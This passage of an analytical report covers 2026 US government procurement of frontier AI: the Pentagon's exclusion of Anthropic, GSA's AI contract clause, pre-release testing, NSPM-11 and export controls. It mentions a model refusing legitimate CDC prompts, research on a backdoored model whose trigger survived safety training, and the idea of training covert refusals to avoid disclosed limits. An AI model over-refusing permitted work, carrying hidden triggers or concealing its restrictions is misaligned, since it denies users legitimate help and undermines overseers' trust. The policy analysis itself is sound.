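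Officials also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor as Palantir. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company had no objection to that use. Michael wrote that the episode still raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

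Testing each new version reduces this danger but cannot remove it. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that they had trained a model to write safe code unless the request contained a certain trigger, and that standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Models can also fail in less sinister ways. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but an army in combat could not wait for such a fix.

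The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

Amodei repeatedly said Anthropic would help the Pentagon move to another supplier if Claude did not suit its needs. Sellers routinely limit how customers may use their products, and an AI developer is well placed to know where its model fails. If an engine maker warns that its engine is unsafe above a certain altitude, an air force can buy another engine, but it has no reason to treat the maker as a saboteur.

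Stating a limit openly also makes sabotage less likely to succeed, because the buyer can plan around it. The Pentagon had known about these two limits for as long as it had used Claude. It granted Anthropic its security clearance while the limits were in force and recorded no supply-chain concern before March 2026.

The government's later conduct also casts doubt on how much danger it saw. In April Anthropic began offering Mythos, a new model with advanced cybersecurity skills, to selected users. Senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on the model. According to news reports cited in the California case, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

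The Pentagon's argument about dependence justifies choosing another supplier. It also justifies keeping Claude out of the products that contractors build for the military, because a commander would depend on Claude in the same way if it were built into Palantir's software. It does not justify barring Claude from the Treasury or telling contractors to stop using it in unrelated commercial work. The D.C. Circuit upheld only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

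### The losses Anthropic forecast and what followed

Anthropic assumed that every measure would stay in force when it forecast a multibillion-dollar loss for 2026. It told the California court in March that, in that case, its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients would fall by 50 to 100 percent.

Anthropic's later results show no such damage. Fortune's summary of the company's securities filing reports that revenue grew by about 144% from the first quarter to the second, and by about 47% from the second to the third, when it reached $17 billion. These figures imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, or about $33 billion over the nine months. If the exclusion had cost Anthropic $3 billion in revenue over that period, the company would still have taken in more than 90% of what it would have otherwise.

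But these results do not test the forecast, because Lin blocked most of the measures after 27 days. According to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, the administration responded by removing the labels and allowing government employees and contractors to keep using Claude. The designation under Section 4713 remained, but it applied only to Pentagon business.

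It is also unclear whether the exclusion caused the slower growth in the third quarter. Growth of 144% in three months is very hard to repeat, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks.

The confirmed losses are much smaller than the forecast. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. A partner that paid the company several million dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to defence. Anthropic has not published a total, and the warnings in its share prospectus include no comparable figure for losses already suffered.

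Companies that build on Claude were less able to absorb the disruption. In a brief quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Some of their members had to redesign products to keep their Pentagon contracts.

Other contractors could not tell what the ban covered. For example, nobody had told them whether they could still deliver a logistics program if they had used Claude to write part of it but the program did not contain Claude.

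After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider eliminating Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor could keep Claude for its commercial customers and use another model for the Pentagon, but it would have to maintain two versions of its product and prove that they were separate. Many small companies would find it cheaper to drop Claude everywhere. The same kind of spillover made accessible software common, but here it would spread the exclusion of a supplier.

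### What other developers accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The table lists the terms OpenAI published and the terms news organisations reported for Google and xAI.

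| Developer | Use it agreed to allow | Limits stated in the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | The model should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight; Google has no veto over lawful operations |
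| xAI | All lawful uses | None made public |
| Anthropic | Refused the lawful-use clause | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare |

OpenAI said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But its limit on autonomous weapons depends on government rules, and Pentagon policy does not prohibit these weapons; it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". OpenAI says the Pentagon could not loosen the limit later by changing its policy, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing.

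OpenAI and the Pentagon added the clause on surveillance in early March, after criticism of their original deal. It covers personal data that the government buys from companies, which was close to Anthropic's concern about gaps in the law. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use OpenAI's service without a further change to the contract. So within days of excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon accepted a written limit on surveillance from OpenAI, which had already agreed to the lawful-use clause.

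OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of their safety filters and have its own security-cleared engineers involved. Amodei dismissed these arrangements as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but he was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal.

If OpenAI's safeguards work as it describes, the company has more technical power to block the Pentagon's requests than Anthropic ever had. Claude's monitoring system on Pentagon networks could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the risk scores it recorded. The majority's reasoning about a supplier's ability to deny the use of its product would therefore apply to OpenAI too. The main difference is that the Pentagon had reached an agreement with OpenAI.

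Google reportedly accepted terms more favorable to the Pentagon, agreeing to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. In May the Pentagon announced similar agreements for its classified networks with companies including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

The Pentagon's demand does not explain all of this loosening, because OpenAI and Google had given up their broadest limits before Hegseth wrote his memo. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policy in January 2024, and Google in February 2025 dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

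Their staff were less accommodating. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

### Buying power against a safety limit

The lawful-use clause is a floor in Tillipman's sense. Floors usually require a supplier to do something for safety, but this one requires it to give up a restriction. It was fairly effective, since Anthropic gave up most of its limits during the negotiations, before anyone threatened it with exclusion. But the government could not get Anthropic to drop the last two, even by threatening it with the loss of business worth far more than the contract.

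The safety value of the remaining limits is uncertain because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. A written prohibition still gives officials grounds to object to a proposed use and gives courts something to interpret. The choice of supplier may matter more. If Amodei is right that today's models are too unreliable for autonomous attacks, another company's model will probably make the same kinds of mistakes.

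The exclusion also gives other developers a reason not to disclose the limits they place on their models. A company now risks being designated a security threat if it writes its restrictions into a contract, but it can avoid that risk, until somebody notices, by training its model to refuse certain tasks without saying so. The government would presumably regard hidden refusals as worse than contractual restrictions, and hidden refusals would fit the legal definition more easily. Henderson warned that whichever supplier replaced Anthropic would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk" the same designation.

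A government with different priorities could use Section 4713 to strengthen safety practices. The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, including an outsider who breaks into the developer's network. If a developer protected its model weights so poorly that a foreign intelligence service could tamper with the next version, the Pentagon could exclude the developer for that reason. Unlike Kaspersky, the developer could then fix the problem.

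## Contract clauses for AI suppliers: the US federal government and California

The Pentagon negotiated its lawful-use term with one developer at a time. Civilian agencies rely more on standard clauses, so one clause can bind many suppliers. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a clause that would have stopped AI suppliers from applying some of their own safeguards to government users. GSA dropped that term after suppliers objected, but kept a requirement that suppliers report changes that weaken a model's safeguards.

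### The budget office's memos and the Energy Department's clause

In April 2025, the White House budget office, OMB, set the general policy for buying AI in memo M-25-22. OMB told agencies to avoid depending on one supplier and to favour American AI. Agencies must also forbid suppliers to train commercial models on non-public government data without permission. These conditions protect competition and the government's information, but they do little to improve how a developer secures its model weights or tests for dangerous capabilities.

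In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies not to buy models with "ideological biases or social agendas", as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) recounts. The order's "unbiased AI principles" require models to answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and stay politically neutral. In December OMB issued guidance that requires AI suppliers to document and disclose more about their models. Some of this documentation could also help with safety, because system cards, which developers write to describe their models, often report tests for dangerous capabilities.

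The Department of Energy has its own neutrality clause, which binds subcontractors at every tier. If a company that runs a national laboratory bought research software from a second company, which had built it on a third company's model, the clause would bind all three. The department treats compliance as material to payment, so a false statement about compliance could bring penalties under the False Claims Act.

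A clause built this way could just as easily make weight security or incident reporting material to payment. Neutrality is much harder to verify than either, because two careful people can disagree about whether an answer on taxes is neutral, whereas an assessor can establish whether a developer encrypts its weights.

### The March and June drafts

GSA released its first draft on 6 March, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. It used an update to its Multiple Award Schedule instead of formal rulemaking, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026), and gave suppliers two weeks to comment. After heavy criticism, it extended the deadline to 3 April. It published a revised draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August.

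The table compares the March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with the June draft. Its description of the June draft comes from Crowell & Moring and from *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). An LLM is a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude.

| Subject | 6 March draft | 17 June draft |
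|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, except through common products such as word processors or in an incidental role |
| Government's licence | "Any lawful Government purpose" | The purposes and scope of work in the contract |
| Refusals | None based on the supplier's own policies | No such ban |
| Foreign AI | Only "American AI Systems", with no foreign components | "Maximize" use of models from US companies free of foreign control; incidental foreign components allowed |
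| Government data | No use for training or for the supplier's other business | Same, with new protection for the supplier's own material |
| Security incidents | Report within 72 hours | Same |
| Weakened safeguards | Report within seven days | Same |
| Upstream model providers | Main contractor responsible for their compliance | Separate flow-down terms for four kinds of company |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Must "ensure" it |

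The June draft narrowed the kinds of work covered, but it applied to all of GSA's contracts and not just those on the Schedule.

### The ban on refusals

Under the March draft, a model "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of its supplier's discretionary policies, but suppliers would not have to retrain the model or change its weights.

That exception matters because developers both train models to refuse harmful requests and run separate filters that check requests and answers. Suppose a health agency's employee asks how to make a virus spread more easily, and a filter blocks the answer under the developer's own rules. The March draft would apparently have required the supplier to switch the filter off for that user, though a refusal trained into the model could have stayed.

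This would have removed the safeguards that are easiest to correct. A developer can adjust a filter quickly, but changing a trained refusal usually means releasing a new version of the model. The draft would also have encouraged developers to train their limits into the model, where customers can't read them. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic created a similar incentive.

GSA had a real problem to solve, because agencies need a way to get suppliers to fix mistaken refusals, such as Claude's at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A clause could require suppliers to correct these refusals promptly, or to make exceptions for vetted staff, without overriding every policy a developer has.

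Pullin and colleagues warned contractors that the refusal ban and the broad licence were among the draft's most significant practical problems. Many contractors resell models they do not control, so they could hardly promise to remove the developer's filters. GSA dropped both terms in June, and the contractors' commercial interest incidentally protected a safety practice.

### American AI and upstream developers

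The March draft banned AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". Read literally, it would have disqualified an American model that relied on a free software library from a Canadian university. It would also have excluded a French developer, however well that developer protected its weights. Because the rule treated allies and adversaries alike, it looks more like protectionist capture than the bans on Kaspersky and DeepSeek do.

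In June GSA replaced the ban with a preference for models from companies incorporated in the US, subject to US law and free of foreign control. It also allowed foreign open-source components and published research if they brought no security risk or foreign control. The preference still favours American developers, but at least it depends on who could give the supplier orders.

GSA had more trouble deciding who should be responsible for a model that a contractor buys from someone else. The June draft let a contractor either pass the terms on to the developer or get a signed attestation from the developer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that neither option was practical. It said that large developers offer standard terms and do not sign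 attestations for individual customers, so a contractor could be liable for something it could not change.

The Coalition suggested that GSA negotiate directly with the frontier developers and publish a list of those it had accepted. This seems a better way to use the government's buying power, since a consultancy with a dozen employees has far less influence over OpenAI than GSA does.

### Data protection and misuse monitoring

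Both drafts barred suppliers from using government data to improve models for other customers or to guide their own sales and strategy. Tillipman (2026) explains in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* that this is broader than the usual promise not to train on a customer's data. A supplier that keeps the usual promise can still study usage logs. A burst of activity in an agency's logs, or a task its staff keep abandoning, may reveal what the agency is working on and will want to buy next.

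The June draft exempted technical records such as processing times, but only if they contained no "government usage context", a phrase it left undefined. Suppliers would have decided for themselves which records qualified, without having to document how. Tillipman proposed asking whether a record exists because the government used the system, and whether it reveals, alone or combined with other records, how the government works. GSA later adopted a similar definition.

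Protecting data can also make misuse harder to prevent. The June draft required suppliers to process government data "without human content review" during normal operations, unless the contracting officer allowed otherwise. If a hacker took over an employee's account and asked the agency's chatbot for help with malware, an automated filter might flag the request, but the developer's staff could need permission to read it. The Coalition asked GSA to clarify whether people could review conversations for safety or abuse.

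The Coalition also objected to the limits on feedback. If a supplier discovered a defect through government use, it might not be allowed to use that information to fix the commercial version, even if the fix contained no government data. Private customers benefited when suppliers made software accessible for agencies. If the Coalition's reading is correct, this clause would prevent some similar benefits.

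The incident rules were stricter than many commercial terms. A supplier had to report an incident within 72 hours, send daily updates until it had solved the problem, and keep its logs for 90 days. The drafts took their definition of an incident from a 2014 information security law. That definition suits a break-in better than a model that deletes files without being asked. The Coalition wanted a separate category for AI incidents.

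The drafts supported developers' safeguards most directly by requiring suppliers to report changes that reduced "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". Under the March version, a supplier might have had to switch off a filter for the government and then report that change as a reduction in its safeguards.

### Secret tests for neutrality

In June, GSA tightened only the neutrality requirement. Suppliers now had to "ensure" that a model met the unbiased AI principles, and officials could test it at any time with benchmarks they did not have to disclose. If a supplier failed to fix a violation and the government ended the contract, the supplier would owe the reasonable costs of removing the system, up to a limit the contracting officer set.

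*Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), from a trade group for small software companies, argued that officials could use undisclosed tests to end contracts arbitrarily, and pointed to the dispute with Anthropic. The group wanted a general description of the tests fixed at signing and a reasonable period to correct problems. GSA had some reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass. But a supplier can hardly correct a model's bias without knowing what the government counts as bias.

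The Coalition added that no current LLM can guarantee truthful answers, so a flat requirement that models "must be truthful" would put every supplier in breach.

The neutrality rule could also have brought back part of the refusal ban. If a model declined to write a one-sided speech about immigration, for example, an official might call the refusal partisan. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to discuss content-moderation policies with their AI providers and to keep records of government-related queries that models declined.

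### The clause now in force

GSA issued the final text of the clause in late September as a class deviation, which allows an agency to depart from its own purchasing regulation before it completes formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October, according to Robles (2026), *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. GSA planned to include it in the Multiple Award Schedule update of 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause binds suppliers whose contracts include it, but GSA can still withdraw it. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is due to follow.

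The final text met many of the remaining objections, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). It normally applies only when the government is buying AI, so it no longer covers a contractor that uses a chatbot internally to draft a report. Suppliers must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and GSA removed the language about partisan judgments. GSA also capped liability for removal costs at 25% of the affected order, so a supplier with a $4 million order would owe at most $1 million.

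The government kept its right to test models for bias, truthfulness and "safety". It may also suspend a model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed the problem. The duty to report weakened safeguards within seven days also remains. If a developer loosened its filters against hacking requests, agencies could learn of it and stop using the model, whereas they get no comparable warning under FedRAMP.

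The supplier may give notice after the change, and it decides whether the change is material. The duty may also miss some developers, because suppliers must now pass their obligations on only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this limit, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model’s authorship". That is sensible for rules about data, but a developer that supplies its model through a cloud host might never handle the data, and so might not have to tell anyone that it had weakened the model's safeguards.

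GSA also relaxed the terms for some open models. Contractors need not pass the foreign-control requirements down to models whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. The exception does not cover models whose developers publish only the weights, which include most of the well-known open models.

Neither the March draft nor the later changes described by Will and Wiley required developers to protect their model weights from theft or to test for dangerous capabilities. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that suppliers were relieved by the final text but still had concerns about how it would work in practice.

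### California's order

California took a different approach from GSA, which was still taking comments on its March draft when Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 30 March 2026. The order gave state officials 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want to sell AI to the state. Companies would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content (such as child sexual abuse material), harmful bias and civil rights violations.

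The order also required the state to do its own review of federal supply-chain-risk designations, so that a designation like Anthropic's would not automatically end a company's sales to California. A developer that loses federal business because it limits the use of its AI for surveillance could then keep California as a large public customer.

That month, GSA wanted suppliers to set aside their own policies on refusals, while California wanted them to show that they had policies against misuse. GSA's clause is now in use, but the California order only started the drafting of requirements. The 120 days ended in late July, and suppliers have nothing to sign until the state turns the recommendations into purchasing rules.

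The planned certification is also a form of self-attestation, since the order did not itself set up outside tests of whether the safeguards work.

### What suppliers tell public buyers

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much public buyers learn from suppliers' descriptions of their own products. It studies the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and intended use. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 US public bodies, created the form for state and local governments, and hundreds of suppliers have used it.

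The researchers collected 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public agencies. Two researchers independently scored each form from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive), then settled their disagreements. They used a published scoring guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms earned the top score on use and its limits. Twenty-two earned the lowest score on training data. One supplier wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure of performance without a number. Others reported figures that a buyer could not check, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported tests used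 a public dataset.

The interviews help explain why. Many suppliers treated the form as advertising, partly because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable register. They also worried that competitors would read the answers there or obtain them under public records laws. Some could not answer at all because they had built their product on another company's model and did not know what data that model had been trained on.

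The forms were still of some use for starting conversations. One agency employee said a supplier had answered more openly because it trusted that the questions were not a trap. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend following up with suppliers and combining the forms with independent audits, pilots or tests. They advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on the forms alone.

The sample was small, and the suppliers interviewed were mostly small companies that sell applications to local governments. A frontier developer knows far more about its own model. Federal clauses can also avoid some of the obstacles the researchers found, because they make disclosure a contractual duty and GSA promised confidentiality in its drafts. California could also keep sensitive answers confidential, as far as its records law allows.

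One of the Coalition's main complaints about the GSA clause was that some contractors lack the information, and confidentiality does not solve that problem. In both drafts, GSA asked suppliers for "existing commercial documentation". A developer that had never tested its model for a danger would have no results to hand over, and this part of the clause would not require it to run the test.

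## Pre-release testing as a condition of selling to the US government

GSA's clause does not require testing before release. Other federal offices do test frontier models at that stage, but developers take part voluntarily. A June 2026 executive order expanded this testing but kept it voluntary, and some lawyers and advocates think the government could use its purchasing to make it compulsory.

### The tests CAISI already runs

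CAISI, the Commerce Department office that evaluated DeepSeek, has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

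Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weakened safeguards, or none, so that evaluators can learn what it could do for someone who got past its refusals. They could not learn this from a finished product that refused every request to attack a network. CAISI can tell a developer about a danger, but it has no power to stop a release.

In June 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Tillipman says the testing continued. The halt makes the tests less useful to other buyers, such as cities and hospitals, because they cannot see the results.

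### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, its model with advanced cybersecurity skills. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled, told officials to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses that threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".

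The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. If a developer planned to give banks and power companies a new model on 1 October, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software, the government could start testing it on 1 September. The public would get the model some time after 1 October.

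The order expressly does not authorize a mandatory licence or preclearance. Tillipman recounts that an earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, and that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, after technology leaders objected. Some of them feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. Within days of the signing, OpenAI said it would give the government early access to its covered models.

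The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The order also sets no consequence if officials find something alarming during the 30 days.

### What is known of the framework

The White House announced in early August that it had finished the framework, but it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as covering certain models whose developers do not release their code.

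The government handed over 132 pages that month, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On 30 October it withheld another 30 records in full, though it had to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. One record is the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model.

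The earliest of these messages is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were apparently deciding who could use new models before they had finished writing the rules.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, treats this as government approval in all but name. That fits what happened to GPT-5.6, but OpenAI agreed to the request, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused.

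### Three routes from voluntary to compulsory

Tillipman argues that agencies could make participation in pre-release testing a condition of doing business with them without anyone calling it a licence. Most visibly, Congress could pass a statute requiring agencies to buy only from developers that take part, much as Section 508 requires them to buy accessible software.

The president could also act without Congress. An executive order would lead to a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which agencies would turn into contract clauses. The Energy Department's political-neutrality clause came about this way.

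The least visible way to encourage or require pre-release testing is through individual purchases, without a general rule, because outsiders would have to piece the policy together from thousands of them. An agency could rate bidders higher for taking part in testing, or a contracting officer could consider participation when judging whether a bidder is "responsible". A main contractor could also require testing from the developer whose model it uses.

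Some of the groundwork already exists. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to support testing for USAi, the GSA platform where agencies try out AI tools. The executive order also links the "covered" label to distribution by directing the cybersecurity agency CISA to help federal agencies, local governments and operators such as rural hospitals get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

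Tillipman expects participation in the review to become a credential, even though the label is a warning that a model is unusually good at hacking. If a model later caused a breach, the official who chose it would want to be able to point to the developer's participation.

### Has any agency asked for it?

As of early December 2026, no public solicitation or contract clause appears to require or reward participation, though classified purchases could be different. PubKGroup, which covers federal contracting, does not list pre-release testing among the main requirements of GSA's June draft.

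The provision closest to a pre-release testing requirement is the government's right to test what it buys, which GSA's March draft already included, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. But the developer may have released the model to everyone else by the time an agency's tests find a danger.

A testing requirement could still emerge from Section 1533 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026. It requires the Pentagon to write a standard method for assessing the AI models it uses, and guidelines for evaluating those it might buy. Basumallik and colleagues note that the method is not due until June 2027 and that the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a powerful hacking model used by 40 specialists could be exempt from the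 mandatory assessment.

Tillipman supports her prediction with FedRAMP, which began as a memo and became law, and with CMMC. But federal security requirements evidently do not always become more binding over time, since the Pentagon suspended part of CMMC three weeks after her article appeared, and OMB had already withdrawn the secure-software attestation.

Agencies may also see little need for a requirement while the leading American developers are volunteering for testing. Tillipman attributes their cooperation partly to procurement, since they all want more government business and had seen what happened to Anthropic. They also had other motives, since developers that cooperate can help shape the rules and argue that a compulsory scheme is unnecessary.

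### NSPM-11 and contract terminations

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum that does make a supplier's conduct a condition of keeping its contracts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security systems to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

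The terminations also cover subcontracts, so a developer could lose its place in another company's product. An agency may terminate for default, which treats the supplier as having broken the contract, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to one year and must report each one to the White House.

One policy bars any company from being able to prevent the use of an AI system on which the military depends, to disable or degrade it, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. The ban applies even if the company never intends to do any of these things. Read literally, the policy conflicts with OpenAI's plan to run its models for the Pentagon in the cloud and keep control of their safety filters. A developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in a deployed model would also be unable to switch the model off on its own, which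 protects a mission under way but could leave a faulty model running.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that observers largely saw the termination rule as a response to the dispute with Anthropic. Breaking Defense points out that the waivers could allow the NSA to keep using Anthropic's Mythos. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring says it expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements.

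Those principles include "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of the AI that national security agencies adopt. An agency could therefore try to end its contract with a developer that repeatedly refused such tests. This is closer to mandatory testing than anything in the executive order, but it applies only to systems the agencies use, not to every model a developer releases.

The memorandum takes a gentler approach to protecting AI technology from theft. It orders agencies to offer "willing" companies threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, and joint exercises in which experts attack the companies' systems. RAND researchers had suggested similar help in 2025.

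### Proposals for an explicit condition

The most direct proposal came from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, three weeks before the executive order. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) urged Trump to make federal contracts conditional on a completed evaluation and a "greenlight for release".

The rule would apply to developers that spent at least $100 million on computing to train frontier models in the past year, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The group preferred a threshold based on the company because a model's abilities also depend on the software around it and the computing power it can use. A threshold based on the model alone might soon be out of date.

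CAISI would develop the tests and provide technical support, possibly with help from the national laboratories, until Congress created a dedicated agency. The tests would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The group suggested further subjects, such as whether a model can copy itself or evade human oversight.

Godoy (2026) reported in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* that a company whose model failed would be ineligible for government contracts. The letter does not set a passing score or specify whether a developer whose newest model failed could keep selling its older ones. Barring the older models too would make the penalty much heavier, but agencies might lose access to a model that had nothing wrong with it.

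Choosing a passing score for cyber capabilities would be hard, because the skill that makes a model dangerous also makes it valuable to the government. If models failed for being too good at hacking, agencies could not buy the ones most useful for defending their networks. The test would have to measure both what a model can do and how well its developer prevents misuse, but the executive order's benchmark covers only capability.

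*Government Procurement of AI* (Hampton 2024), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had proposed a milder approach. Agencies would define the conditions in which they planned to use a system and favour bids that showed low risk in those conditions. Developers would not have to pass a test, but agencies would have no reason to ask about risks outside their planned use, such as pathogen risks when a tax agency buys a chatbot for letters.

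Tillipman wants a published method that accredited outside assessors could apply, with the classified details in a separate annex. The NSA would contribute its knowledge of threats, and CAISI would manage the public standard.

### Objections to making the tests compulsory

Tillipman accepts that the test questions have to stay secret, but she objects to also hiding the threshold and what the result means. A company that lost a contract could challenge the published scoring, but it might never get a court to examine the benchmark behind it.

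Secrecy also favours companies that have already seen the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. This does limited harm to their government sales while participation is optional. If an agency made participation a minimum requirement for sales, these developers would have to meet a condition they had never read, and the requirement could end up serving established companies by shielding them from competition.

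The evaluator may also have a stake in the outcome. The NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos and is part of the Pentagon, which is fighting Anthropic in court. An agency in that position could be too harsh on a supplier it distrusts, or too slow to clear a tool it would like to keep to itself.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that reviewers step aside when their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. That rule would probably stop the NSA's specialists from reviewing Anthropic's models today, even though they are some of the government's best judges of cyber risk. CAISI could replace them, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

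Developers worry that testing will delay their releases. In the one well-documented case, GPT-5.6, twelve days passed between the limited release and the reported approval, a short time compared with how long it takes to develop a frontier model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that the review period may be too short to find every danger.

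The hardest objection to answer is that developers that do not want to sell to the government, such as DeepSeek, would lose nothing by skipping the test. Even a developer that passes could misuse its model internally or have it stolen before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted developers to report incidents whether or not they had released the model, because unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos in April.

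### Export controls

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used a power that does not depend on government purchases. It ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

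*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from RUSI, reports that Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Both models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

Commerce probably relied on its power to impose an export licence requirement by letter, without public comment. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but incomplete. Model weights fit the rules well, but it is unclear whether a foreigner who types a question into an American chatbot is receiving an export.

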